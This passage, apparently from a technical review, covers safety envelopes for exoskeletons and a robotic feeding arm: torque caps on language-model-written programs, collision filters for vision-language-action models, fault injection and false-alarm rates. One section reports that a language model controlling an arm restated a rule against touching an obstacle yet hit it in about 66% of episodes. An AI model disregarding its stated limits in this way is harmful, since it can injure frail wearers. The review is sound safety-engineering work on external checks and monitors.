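Across the three tasks, biceps activity fell by 29.4% and triceps activity by 35.2% compared with wearing no exoskeleton. Lower muscle activity did not always mean better assistance. The first 6-astra curling program cut triceps activity by 39.2%, but it felt abrupt to the participant and made lowering hard. The revised version cut it by only 20.6%, and he was satisfied with it. With one participant and short trials, differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

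Ma and colleagues also tried the revised 6-astra programs in unexpected situations. When the participant dropped the water bag early in the task, the exoskeleton kept helping him lift, and his left triceps worked about 50% harder than in a normal trial. In a similar test with the box, he felt resistance while his hands were still supporting it. When he raised his arm sideways before bending the elbow, the help was too weak and his triceps activity more than tripled, possibly because he had to hold up the exoskeleton as well.

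### What the limits could and could not prevent

The limits guaranteed that even a badly written program could not request more than 9 N m or make the torque jump, but they may rarely have taken effect. One 6-astra curling program never requests more than 1.55 N m, about a sixth of the cap.

The first programs' worst failures could still occur well within the limits. Holding a 2 kg dumbbell 30 cm from the elbow with the forearm horizontal takes about 6 N m, and the forearm and hand add roughly 2 N m. A program that applied the full 9 N m would more than support the weight, so the wearer would have to push down to lower the arm. If he had already put the dumbbell down, straightening his arm against 9 N m would take a push of up to 30 N at the hand. A healthy young man can manage that, but someone with weak triceps might be unable to straighten the arm.

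Limiting torque that opposes the joint's motion, as suggested in the hazard list, works poorly here because upward torque helps a wearer who is lowering a heavy bag but obstructs one who is lowering an empty hand. The programs received the elbow's angle and speed, the time and their own previous torque command, so they had no direct measurement of whether the hand was full. The limiting software had no load sensor either. A sensor in the palm would let the envelope withdraw assistance when the hand is empty, including after the wearer drops an object.

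The zero-torque response is reasonable for an elbow whose wearer can support the load alone, but not for Device A's loaded knee. The limiting software also ran on the same computer as the generated program, so the motors would need their own timeout in case that computer crashed. Separating the program from the envelope matters more here than for a policy that changes twice a year, because a language model can write a new program within minutes.

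### Instructions do not work as limits

Putting the limits in the model's instructions instead may not keep the robot within them. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, tested this on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm has to complete a household task without disturbing an obstacle. GPT-6-Astra controlled the arm by writing code, and its instructions forbade touching the obstacle. The model identified the obstacle and repeated the rule in its written reasoning, but the arm still hit the obstacle in about 66% of episodes.

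The researchers then had a separate program check the rule. The model proposes a route as a series of points, and the arm moves only if the checker finds that the route avoids a box drawn around the obstacle. A further step chooses a direction for the gripper that keeps it away from the obstacle. Collisions fell to 8.1%, and task success rose from 50% to 81.2%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the length of the conversation is part of the problem. By the time the arm nears the obstacle, the model's input contains tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and the rule is near the beginning. The separate checker stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation, so the conversation's length does not affect the checker.

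### Collision filters for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into arm motions, usually in short batches. It has no readable program to check, so a filter has to examine the motions themselves. Several groups have built such filters around π0.5, a widely used VLA, without retraining it. They all use a control barrier function to keep the arm away from obstacles, but differ in how they decide what counts as an obstacle.

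*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced both SafeLIBERO and the first of these filters. A second model identifies the object in the scene that the arm is most likely to hit. Depth cameras locate that object, and the software fits an ellipsoid around it. The filter then adjusts each command to keep an ellipsoid around the gripper clear of the object's ellipsoid. Safety improved, and task success also rose because the unfiltered arm had often knocked over objects that then blocked its target.

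The filter is proven to keep the gripper from hitting the obstacle, yet 31.1% of episodes with the full range of motion ended in a collision. The proof holds only if the system has identified the right object and enclosed it completely. In practice, the system sometimes chose the wrong object or got the right one's position wrong. The system also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre to remove noise, which can cut off the ends of a long object. The filter did not protect the rest of the arm.

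A filter that locates the obstacle only at the start also fails when the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates every object's position 20 times a second. It identifies the object the robot is supposed to touch from the VLA's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image influence the model's output, and treats everything else as an obstacle. With moving obstacles, this filter reduced collisions to 26.9%, compared with 70.8% for a filter that used the obstacle's exact starting position and never updated it. The filter that never updated did better with still obstacles.

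Reading the target from the VLA makes the filter depend on the policy it is supposed to check. If Device B's policy mistook the user's nose for the mouth, its attention would probably be on the nose, and the filter would allow contact there.

The software in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space without naming obstacles, and computes a function that is zero at every surface and positive in between. It guards the whole arm and anything the gripper holds. Guarding the held object raised the share of episodes without a collision from 76.7% to 91.2%. On Device B, the held object is the spoon.

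Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks one moving hazard by camera. In tests with the filter, a small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes, down from 11 without it, but completed tasks also fell from 13 to 11.

| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions without and with filter | Task success without and with filter |
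|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Still | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

The rows come from different versions of the benchmark, so small differences between them mean little. For a direct comparison, Wilkinson and colleagues ran the VLSA filter under their own rules and told it which object was the obstacle. It collided about three times as often as their own filter (27.0% against 8.8%) but completed more tasks (68.1% against 55.5%). Both filters completed just over half of the tasks without a collision.

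SafeLIBERO puts an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path every time, so ordinary use should produce fewer collisions. Even so, if Device B made 30 trips to the mouth in a meal and collided on 8.8% of them, it would hit something two or three times. Speed and force limits therefore have to make those collisions harmless.

When no command satisfies the constraint, Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm, while Agarwal's carries out the policy's original command even though the filter has just classified it as unsafe. If this happens while the spoon is in someone's mouth, Device B should instead use the fallback described earlier, in which the arm yields and then retracts.

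### Where, how hard and when

A filter built to prevent collisions has to make an exception for the object the robot is meant to handle. The simplest exception removes that object from the list of obstacles, as Wilkinson and colleagues' physical robot does by clearing it from the map. This is acceptable when the object is a banana, but a feeding arm's target is a mouth, so the exception would remove protection from the most vulnerable thing in the scene. Agarwal notes that tasks requiring contact with the hazard need more than a keep-out region.

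The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) says that a contact constraint has to limit the size of the force, how fast it changes and how much builds up over an impact, with different limits for different regions and phases of the task. The table below shows how that might look for Device B. The values are examples, and those for the mouth would have to come from measurements of experienced carers.

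| Phase | Where the spoon may be | Speed limit | Force limit | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | At least 2 cm from the lips | 0.07 m/s over the last 10 cm | 2 N, then retract | User faces the arm and has swallowed |
| Entry | Inside the open mouth, up to 3 cm past the lips | 0.05 m/s | 3 N | Mouth is open |
| Eating | Where it stopped | Zero, but yields to a push | 3 N | Lips have closed |
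| Withdrawal | Back along the same path | 0.05 m/s | 3 N, then yield | Mouth has opened again |

Contact also makes the mathematics harder. In free air, the distance to the face varies smoothly, so a barrier function can use it. Once the spoon touches something, the force depends on how far the arm pushes and the stiffness of the surface, and it can rise sharply within a millimetre. The robot's equations change again when the spoon starts to slide. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single smooth barrier or Lyapunov function often stops being valid across such changes, so a designer may need a separate one for each phase.

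Someone or something also has to determine the current phase. An open mouth can mean that the user wants food, is speaking or is about to cough, and a force sensor cannot tell these apart.

### Limits that depend on meaning

One solution is to let a model interpret the scene and set suitable limits. In *Embodiment Meets Environment*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a caregiving robot that works this way. Its software represents the robot, the tool it holds, and nearby people and objects as a linked map. A language model takes the map, the task and the user's preferences as input and writes constraints in a fixed format. Each constraint specifies a part of the robot, an object or person, a quantity, a rule and a number. For example, if the user is watching television during a meal, the model might limit the arm's speed and keep it out of the user's line of sight.

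These are soft constraints, which a barrier filter follows when it can. Engineers set the hard constraints in advance, such as joint limits and a minimum distance from people while the robot holds a knife, and the language model cannot change them. The model takes about two seconds to write the soft constraints, which it does once for each skill, such as bringing food to the mouth. The filter takes about 0.15 milliseconds, so it can react to a person's movements within a control cycle.

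The researchers compared the model's constraints with lists written by three human annotators, using a perfect map of each scene to exclude camera error. For feeding, 91.0% of the model's constraints were valid, and it missed 5.2% of those it should have found. For grooming, 86.0% were valid, and it missed 11.0%. In simulation, the robot satisfied all constraints 96.1% of the time when feeding someone who was watching television, but only 65.9% of the time when bathing someone in bed.

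The user trial had five participants per scenario, aged 20 to 26. In a social meal, they rated the full system significantly higher than a version without the constraints for perceived safety, appropriate behaviour and satisfaction, and this held for each of the two robot arms. Participants also gave high ratings in a shared cooking task, where the robot turned its knife away when a person approached. The researchers did not test an unconstrained version of that task because they considered it too dangerous. These ratings show that the robot's behaviour made sense to a few young adults, but they do not measure the risk of injury to someone who cannot move away.

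The language model sets constraints on distance, region, orientation and speed, but not force. During feeding, the robot switches to a compliant controller and stops if the force exceeds a preset threshold. This threshold does not depend on the language model's interpretation of the task, even though force is the quantity that has to change most between care tasks.

*A Semantic-Aware Framework for Safe and Intent-Integrative Assistance in Upper-Limb Exoskeletons* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. According to Ma and colleagues, it uses the meaning of the task to set the exoskeleton's control mode, impedance and speed, and replans when it detects an anomaly. This gives the model indirect control over force, because torque rises in proportion to stiffness. A model that misidentifies an empty cup as a full kettle could set the stiffness to three times what the task needs and push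 the cup towards the wearer's face three times as hard.

### When an unverified model sets verified limits

A proof about a safety filter shows that the robot will stay within its limits, but not that those limits are right. Suppose a user tells Device B to hurry, and a language model raises the speed limit near the face to 0.5 metres per second. The filter would enforce that limit, but the collision formula predicts a force of about 306 N on a head resting against a support, nearly five times the industrial limit. A missing constraint is just as dangerous, because the filter has nothing to enforce. Zhang and colleagues report that current models misjudge how much force is acceptable, where it may be applied and how much precision a task needs.

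The remedy is a set of outer limits that the model can tighten but never loosen. For speed, force and torque,

limit in use = the smaller of the outer limit and the model's limit

If the model gives no limit, the outer one applies. For quantities that must not fall too low, such as distance from the eyes or support torque at a loaded knee, the filter uses the larger of the two limits instead. The rule is a few lines of code, so engineers can verify it completely, whatever model they connect to it.

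Tightening a limit can also cause harm. Suppose Device A's knee is moving at 4 radians per second and is 20 degrees from its limit. With the safety margins calculated earlier, it needs 15.5 degrees to stop, so it is safe. If a model now moves the limit 10 degrees closer, only 10 degrees remain, and the monitor trips and brakes with full torque. The envelope should therefore accept a new limit only once the device's current state is recoverable under that limit.

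Too many limits can leave the robot with no permitted motion. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, an earlier system often invented constraints that conflicted with one another, and the arm stopped short of its goal. Their own filter has a different problem because it can change a command only by a fixed maximum amount. If the policy's command needs a larger correction to be safe, the calculation has no solution and a fallback controller has to take over.

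### Training limits into the policy

Another approach is to train the policy to be gentle. In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to hug people, shake hands and help them stand up. The policy receives a force limit as an input, which the user can set between 5 and 15 N for each task. Training rewards the policy for moving as if soft springs connected the robot's arms to the intended motion. In a test of how hard someone had to push to move the robot's arm, two policies trained without this method required peak forces of 24.6 and 51.1 N, while the new policy yielded at much lower forces.

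The policy has learned to treat the limit as a target, but nothing enforces it. Real forces occasionally exceeded it by 1 to 3 N. In training, the penalty for excessive force did not begin until 10 N above the limit, so with a 5 N limit, a simulated contact could reach 15 N before that penalty applied.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, combined training with enforcement. They trained a dressing policy in simulation using vision alone, then refined it with 192 real dressing attempts in which it also received force readings and a penalty for pulling too hard. Outside the policy, an impedance controller kept the robot arm compliant, and the trial ended if the force exceeded 18 N. In 264 trials, twelve people moved their arms as if to scratch their head or reach into a pocket. The refined policy covered an average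 of 85% of the arm's length with the sleeve.

One comparison system used the original vision policy but rejected any action that a learned model predicted would exceed a force threshold. In simulation, the sleeve covered 37% of the upper arm with this system, 36% with the vision policy alone and 64% with the refined policy. Hao and colleagues explain that forces are hard to predict when the person's arm is moving. The result is evidence against filters that rely on learned force predictions, but it provides little evidence about filters that act on measured force, such as the 18 N stop.

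The stop was necessary partly because the policy took about one second per step, and training cannot make a policy react between steps. If a sleeve stretches like a spring with a stiffness of 200 N per metre and the person pulls away at 0.2 metres per second, the force reaches 18 N in 0.45 seconds, before the policy outputs its next action.

The best-known example of training VLAs for safety is SafeVLA (2025), which uses reinforcement learning with safety constraints. Hu and colleagues argue that such methods usually treat safety as a penalty weighed against success, so the robot's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation still depends on how well the model generalises. More demonstrations may not help much either. Xu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which ten times as many collision-free demonstrations reduced the collision rate by less than three percentage points.

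Enforcing limits can also disrupt the controller's behavior. Hu and colleagues found that their filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, and the VLA then behaved erratically and failed to finish the task. In Wilkinson and colleagues' tests, the VLA sometimes kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. A policy trained to stay within the limits should need fewer corrections from the filter.

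Device B should therefore use both methods, with the trained limit far enough below the enforced one that normal errors do not trigger the enforced limit. If its policy overshoots by up to 3 N, as the humanoid did, engineers could train it to stay below 5 N against the outside of the face and enforce a limit of 8 N. Reaching the enforced limit would then suggest something unusual had happened.

### One envelope for many tasks

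A single fixed limit has to allow the robot's most demanding task, so it becomes looser for every other task as the controller becomes more general. For feeding, 8 N is enough. If Device B also washes its user, it may have to lift an arm weighing about 4 kg, which takes nearly 40 N. A fixed limit of 40 N would then let a feeding error press the spoon's rim into the face at 200 N/cm², almost twice the industrial limit.

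Device A has the same problem, even with only one joint. Standing up may require all 40 N m, while swinging a free leg might need 8 N m. With a cap of 8 N m, a faulty command lasting 100 milliseconds would turn an unresisted leg by less than 5 degrees, compared with the 23 degrees calculated earlier for full torque.

A general limit can protect the wearer much less than a limit set for one task. In Ma and colleagues' exoskeleton, each program handled one task, but the same 9 N m cap applied to all of them. A 2 N m cap would have been enough for the curling program that never requests more than 1.55 N m. With that cap, the wearer would never have to push with more than about 7 N at the hand to straighten an empty arm. A person could approve a higher cap for the water bag, and a revised program could not raise its own cap.

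Separate envelopes for separate tasks solve the problem only if the robot selects the right one, so the selection is a safety function. A language model is the most flexible way to select an envelope but also the hardest to verify. Simple physical signals are more dependable. Device B's spoon could have a connector that holds the force limit at 8 N while the spoon is attached, whatever task the model has identified. Device A can use two foot-load sensors to choose between the limits for a free leg and a loaded one, and apply the brake if the sensor readings conflict.

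This is awkward for the exoskeleton policies that no longer divide movement into modes, because they provide no label for selecting the envelope's limits. The envelope has to make a few coarse distinctions itself, such as whether the foot is loaded and whether there is a seat behind the wearer.

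## Testing for harm that the envelope lets through or causes

Some dangers remain even when the limits are right for the task. The exoskeleton programs written by language models hindered their wearer without exceeding a torque limit, and a fallback controller that takes over needlessly can cause a fall. Engineers therefore have to test for residual failures, which are harms that the envelope lets through while working as designed and harms that it causes.

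| Residual failure | Example | Test that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm within the limits | Device A pushes at the wrong moment in the stride, or its cuff presses on the same skin all day | Mistimed torque during perturbed walking; day-long pressure measurements; a search for the worst permitted commands |
| Wrong picture of the state | A sensor drifts, a cuff slips, data arrives late, or a hand blocks Device B's camera | Fault injection |
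| Wrong model of the person | A spasm, sudden weakness or an unexpected turn of the head | Simulated patients and instrumented dummies |
| Shared cause | One faulty sensor misleads both the policy and the monitor | Faults injected into every part that both depend on |
| Harm from the envelope | A false alarm locks the knee in mid-stride | Deliberate fallbacks in a harness |

### The right torque at the wrong time

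A torque limit allows any push below the limit, whether or not it helps the wearer. *Exoskeletons need to react faster than physiological responses to improve standing balance* (Beck, Shepherd and colleagues, 2023) tested ankle exoskeletons on ten people standing on a platform that suddenly moved backwards. In some trials, the exoskeleton began to push 68 milliseconds after the platform moved, reached 30 N m and faded. In others, an identical push began after 171 milliseconds. In the nine people analysed, the early push produced a 9% increase in the size of platform movement they could withstand half the time. The late push produced no significant improvement. People need about 130 milliseconds to produce their own corrective torque at the ankle, so the late push came after the body had begun to respond.

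More torque is not reliably better either. In *More isn't always better*, a 15 N m push at the ankle reduced body sway in every participant, by an average of 7%. A 30 N m push reduced sway by 9% on average, but individual results ranged from 2.6 cm less sway to 1.2 cm more. Choosing the torque by its average effect would therefore make some wearers less stable. Frail users may need much lower limits. *Exercise with a wearable hip-assist robot improved physical function and walking efficiency* warns that more than 10 N m at the hip can make walking unstable for older people with weak muscles.

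A trial that measures only metabolic energy use can miss the effect of delayed assistance. *Effects of Assistance Delay on Joint Mechanics and Energetics* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned hip controller on eight healthy adults, with delays from 40 to 320 milliseconds. Longer delays reduced the mechanical work that the device saved at the hip, but metabolic energy use showed no clear trend. The study stopped at 320 milliseconds because people in pilot tests found longer delays uncomfortable, so it provides little evidence about delays long enough to be dangerous. Such delays do occur. The hip exoskeleton in *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton* took 300 to 1,000 milliseconds on average to recognise a change of terrain, and 1,000 milliseconds is about a whole stride.

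In experiments with powered knee prostheses, researchers made the prosthesis behave as though the wearer were on different terrain. According to the review *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, the effect of these errors on balance depended strongly on when in the stride they occurred and how much they changed the mechanical work done by the device. *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses* adds that some errors did not disturb stability. On Device A, a wrong torque of 20 N m adds 0.7 J of work if the knee turns 2 degrees and 10.5 J if it turns 30 degrees. These results suggest that engineers should inject errors separately in each phase of the stride, starting with those that add or remove the most work.

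In *Once-per-step control of ankle-foot prosthesis push-off work*, Kim and Collins (2015) varied the push from an ankle prosthesis at each step while ten people walked with a simulated amputation. They timed the variation to stabilise the walker, destabilise them or do neither, and kept the average work constant. A daily average of torque or energy would not distinguish these conditions, so test logs have to keep the data from each step.

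### Missed help and growing reliance

Wearers learn to expect help, so its absence can disturb them. In *Users Maintain Task Accuracy and Gait Characteristics During Missed Exoskeleton Actuations*, Wu, Baum and colleagues had 15 people walk 1,900 strides each in ankle exoskeletons that skipped 32 pushes at random. The walkers still hit their stepping targets, and the length and width of their steps did not change, but their joints moved quite differently. Hip bending increased by 0.95 to 1.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d, for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large) and knee bending by 1.23 to 1.72, depending on the strides used for comparison. The foot also pointed down less at push-off, and that movement did not return to normal until the fifth stride after a missed push.

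The researchers suggest that the walkers had reduced their own effort at the ankle because they had learned to rely on the device. They could use their hips to make up for a missing push, but a Device A wearer may not have the strength to do so. University of Michigan's *Even robots make mistakes* also describes some walkers who kept compensating after a missed push, bending their hips more even when the next pushes came on time.

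In *Impact of Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms on Step Characteristics*, Wu and Stirling tested how many errors people accept. Their 22 participants walked with 0%, 2%, 5%, 7% or 10% of pushes missing and rated the device from 1 to 5.

| Missing pushes | Predictability | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| 2% | 3.16 | 3.23 |
| 5% | 2.66 | 2.82 |
| 7% | 2.64 | 2.82 |
| 10% | 2.53 | 2.14 |

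Both ratings fell below the neutral score of 3 between error rates of 2% and 5%. This result measures acceptance rather than safety, because the study excluded anyone who used a walking aid and the errors only withheld help. In *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control*, the controller made errors on less than 1% of steps, but wearers felt a mild misstep when the device failed to help swing the leg forward.

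Teams also have to test reliance over time. They could measure how well a wearer recovers when the device's help is missing, on the first day and again after several weeks of use, with the wearer in a harness both times. If recovery gets worse, losing that help has become more dangerous, even though the controller has not changed.

A small, sustained force can cause harm within a day. Suppose Device A's policy holds an unnecessary torque of 5 N m, an eighth of its peak. A cuff 0.20 metres from the knee then pushes with 25 N. If a fold in the strap concentrates this force on 20 cm², the pressure is 12.5 kPa, above the 9 kPa that muscle should tolerate indefinitely according to the rat-muscle curve. A ten-minute test would not reveal the problem, but an artificial leg with pressure sensors under the cuff can run through a full day of recorded movement without risk to anyone's skin.

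### Faults in what the device senses

Fault injection means creating a fault on purpose and watching what the whole system does. Device A's margins allow only one degree of error in the knee angle, so modest errors are enough to use them up.

| Injected fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Angle sensor drifts by 1 degree an hour | After 8 hours, the monitor trips up to 8 degrees late |
| Cuff has 10 mm of play, 200 mm from the knee | Leg and frame differ by about 3 degrees |
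| Data arrives 50 milliseconds late at 4 radians per second | The knee has already turned another 11 degrees |
| Device B's last clear image is 0.3 seconds old and the head moves at 0.10 metres per second | The face is 3 cm closer, more than the 2 cm gap in front of the lips |

Drift is the hardest of these to notice because each reading looks plausible. A monitor that reacts only when two sensors differ by several degrees will miss the error for hours. Testers should therefore inject slow drifts as well as sudden failures. Device A could also check its zero point whenever the wearer sits with the leg in a known position.

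Simulation allows many more of these tests than hardware does. The fault injector in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) reproduces motor shutdown, a loose joint, noisy readings and sensor drift. It changes the simulated motors, joints and sensors instead of just adding noise to the commands, so the simulated joint moves as a loose joint would.

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected eight kinds of fault into the images, instructions, surroundings, actions and timing of simulated robot arms. Their software confirms that the fault occurred, then checks for safety violations separately from task completion. Across two policies and six tasks, 82 valid runs completed the task despite a violation. In one example, a robot let go of an object before the receiver was ready. Device B's test records also need to separate safety from task completion, because otherwise a spoonful that scrapes the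 lips before reaching the mouth would count as a success.

### Spasms, weakness and unexpected movement

A device can measure its own state correctly and still mispredict what the wearer will do. Simulated patients let engineers test behaviour that would be dangerous to provoke in a person. Chavarrías and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on simulated legs with varying degrees of spasticity, randomly altering the reflex settings by about 10% to represent differences between people. Their learned controller reduced peak torque on the knee by an average of 10.6% compared with a conventional compliant controller. But in the most severe group, it stopped more than 11 degrees short of a straight leg.

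Wearable robots are not currently recommended for people above grade 1+ on the Modified Ashworth Scale, which rates spasticity up to grade 4. The researchers simulated grades 2 and 3, but not grade 4. A good simulated result at grade 3 is therefore a reason to do more testing, but it does not justify fitting the device to a patient with that level of spasticity.

An earlier simulation in *Feedback Control of an Exoskeleton for Paraplegics* (2018) represented spasticity as unplanned torque at the wearer's knees and included pushes on the exoskeleton from in front and behind. A controller that used machine learning recovered from forward pushes of up to 750 N, while one with a fixed gait became unstable above 300 N. For an envelope, the most useful result of such a test is the force at which recovery fails.

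Engineers can test that point physically with an instrumented dummy, which carries sensors where a person could be hurt. Device A's dummy would need a leg of realistic weight and a motor at the knee to act as muscle. The monitor trips 15.5 degrees before the limit and allows for a 10 N m push. If the dummy pushes with 20 N m at 4 radians per second, the earlier calculation gives a stopping distance of 22 degrees, so the leg should hit its mechanical stop, and the test would show how hard. If the leg reaches the stop with only a 10 N m push, the model behind the guarantee is wrong.

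Sudden muscle weakness needs its own test. Suppose one leg carries the wearer's whole body with the knee bent 22 degrees, which takes about 56 N m to hold. The wearer's muscles supply 20 N m and the motor can supply 40 N m, so together they can hold the position. If the muscles give out, the motor alone is not enough and the knee sinks. A test can check whether the brake engages in time by using a dummy that has a motor in place of muscles and switches that motor off.

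For Device B, the dummy would be a head with force sensors behind the lips and teeth, a neck that can turn and a jaw that can close on the spoon. Scripted movements will miss some real behaviour, so engineers should also search for dangerous movements. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023) trains simulated users to make an assistive robot fail while a second network penalises movements that do not look human. The method found natural movements that caused failures even in policies trained to be robust. "Natural" means similar to the simulated human, so movements common in people with tremor or spasticity may count as unnatural unless the training data includes them.

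Another response is to detect unfamiliar movement and stop assisting. In *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025), Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues ran seven neural networks that each estimated the wearer's position in the stride. The estimates agreed during walking and jogging, which the networks were trained on, and usually disagreed during other movements. When the disagreement passed a threshold, the exoskeleton released its cables. In tests with three new users on an outdoor course, the system correctly classified 87.6% of the data as familiar or unfamiliar movement, but only 71.1% on shallow stairs.

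The monitor withdrew assistance an average of 0.33 seconds after an unfamiliar movement began. In 5 of 11 transitions, the wearer received mistimed torque, with an average peak of 17 N m. A 0.33-second delay would be far too long for Device A's knee, which could turn 76 degrees in that time at 4 radians per second. Tourk and colleagues also warn that disengaging is unsafe for some people, particularly those who depend on assistance. A monitor whose networks were trained on healthy walkers may flag an impaired gait as unfamiliar, so it could withdraw assistance most often from the people who need it most.

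### When one fault defeats both the policy and the monitor

The estimate that two safeguards will rarely fail together holds only if their failures are independent. Suppose Device A's policy gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000. With independent failures, a dangerous command reaches the wearer once in a million hours. But if 1% of the dangerous commands come from a faulty sensor that also prevents the monitor from detecting them, that fault alone lets one through every 100,000 hours. This is ten times as often, and a better trip rule would not reduce the rate.

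Shared parts are easy to overlook. In the exoskeleton of Tourk and colleagues, the monitor and the gait estimator share their sensors and a small computer. This is reasonable for research with healthy people, but a crash of that computer could stop both. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), by Yang, Liu and colleagues, describes how an early error can also spread by changing the information that later parts of a system receive.

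To test for shared causes of failure, engineers list everything that the policy and the monitor both use, including cables, clocks, power supplies and calibration files. They then disturb each item and check that some independent part still brings the device to a safe state. The list should also include human errors. If a therapist enters the wrong range of motion for the wearer's knee, the policy, filter and monitor may all work correctly but apply the wrong limit.

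### How false alarms add up

A false alarm hands control to the fallback when the policy was safe. Suppose Device A's monitor checks each policy command, 100 times a second, for 8 hours a day. It makes

100 × 3,600 × 8 = 2.88 million decisions a day

At one false trip per million decisions, the fallback takes over needlessly about 2.9 times a day. If 1% of these takeovers end in a fall, the wearer falls about once every 35 days. If the policy alone would cause falls less often than that, the wearer would be safer without this monitor.

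More generally,

falls per day = N × p × q

where N is the number of decisions a day, p the chance of a false trip per decision and q the chance that a fallback ends in a fall. As an example target, suppose false alarms may cause no more than one fall in ten years of daily use. Then p × q must be below about 1 in 10 billion.

| False trips per decision | How often the fallback takes over needlessly | Fallbacks that may end in a fall |
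|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 2.9 times a day | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | Every 3.5 days | 1 in 1,050 |
| 1 in 100 million | Every 35 days | 1 in 105 |

Reducing the monitor's false alarms tenfold prevents as many falls from false alarms as making the fallback ten times less likely to cause a fall. Improving the fallback should usually come first, because it also protects the wearer when the alarm is real. It also lets engineers keep the monitor sensitive, whereas raising the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms makes the monitor miss more real failures.

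Running the monitor in the 1,000 Hz torque loop, as Device A's knee requires, multiplies the number of decisions by ten. At one false trip per million decisions, the wearer would fall every three or four days. But the faster loop also leaves time to check several readings before tripping. If random noise makes one reading in 1,000 look dangerous, and the readings are independent, three in a row will look dangerous about once in a billion. Requiring three in a row would therefore produce one false trip every 35 days and delay a trip by only 2 milliseconds, in which a knee moving at 4 radians per second turns half a degree. Waiting does not help against drift or a slipped cuff, which make every reading wrong in the same direction.

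Research monitors are not yet close to these rates. Tourk and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.5% of the training data as unfamiliar. At 100 decisions a second, that rate would produce 14,400 false decisions in Device A's day. False decisions tend to come in runs, but even if each run lasted half a second, the fallback would take over 288 times. On the outdoor course, the monitor wrongly classified about 11% of level walking as unfamiliar. Each such error would put Device A's wearer through a fallback, whereas a healthy person loses a little help.

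User ratings would not reveal the problem, because wearers might well rate the device as reliable until they fell. If Device A's wearer takes 3,000 strides a day, 2.9 false trips affect only about 0.1% of those strides, far below the 2% to 5% at which people began to rate an exoskeleton as unpredictable.

### Forcing the fallback in a harness

Testers have to estimate q by deliberately triggering the fallback while the wearer is in a harness. Triggering it only during quiet standing would make it look safer than it is. Tourk and colleagues' monitor was 89.1% accurate during steady activity but only 65.5% accurate within half a second of a change in activity, so false alarms are likely to cluster when the wearer is starting, stopping or sitting down. Testers should trigger the fallback at those moments and in every phase of the stride.

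A fallback can also work as designed and still be wrong for the situation. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because it pulled over when it should have stayed still. The equivalent on Device A would be lowering the wearer towards a seat that is no longer there.

Switching off the motor may not restore the wearer's normal balance. In *Does a Passive Unilateral Lower Limb Exoskeleton Affect Human Static and Dynamic Balance Control?*, an unpowered exoskeleton tended to slow recovery after a platform moved. The difference was not statistically significant, but the effect size was large (partial eta squared of 0.19). Harness tests should therefore compare the fallback with the normal controller and, if the person can stand without the device, with no device.

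Perturbed-walking tests measure how much disturbance a person can withstand. *A Personalized Dynamic Balance Evaluation Paradigm for Hip Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking* (2026) uses a treadmill to create slips while a hip exoskeleton applies one of 46 torque patterns. Each of three participants completed 184 slips with torque and 40 without, in about half an hour of recorded walking. The researchers measured how much the whole body rotated, which can reveal a loss of balance before anyone falls. Results from one person may not apply to another. In *Systematic Evaluation of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Parameters for Enhancing Gait Stability*, Tagliaferri and Kang (2026) varied the size and duration of hip torque during slips in eight healthy adults and found that the best combination differed widely from person to person.

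For standing, *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) finds a person's balance threshold with an algorithm that adjusts each disturbance based on earlier results. A trial succeeds if the person keeps their balance without stepping or uncrossing their arms. Device A's team could measure this threshold with the normal controller and again just after a fallback. If the threshold is much lower after the fallback, the fallback leaves the wearer vulnerable to the next disturbance.

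The participants in these studies were far healthier than Device A's wearer, who could not safely go through 184 slips. *Efficacy of stumble recovery assistance in a knee exoskeleton* instead tested people with a simulated impairment. Engineers can use such volunteers and weighted dummies to remove the worst faults before running a few carefully supervised trials with intended users.

Every test also needs a good recording, because data on failures and near misses during contact is scarce, according to Zhang and colleagues. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), volunteers acted out an accident for investigators to explain. The investigators traced one fall to a power failure because the onboard recorder showed every reading drop to zero at that moment. They were less certain about another fall because data from the muscle sensors was missing.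 Device A's recorder should therefore store the policy's command, the envelope's correction and the measured torque separately, along with the reason for each envelope trip.

### Searching for the worst permitted command

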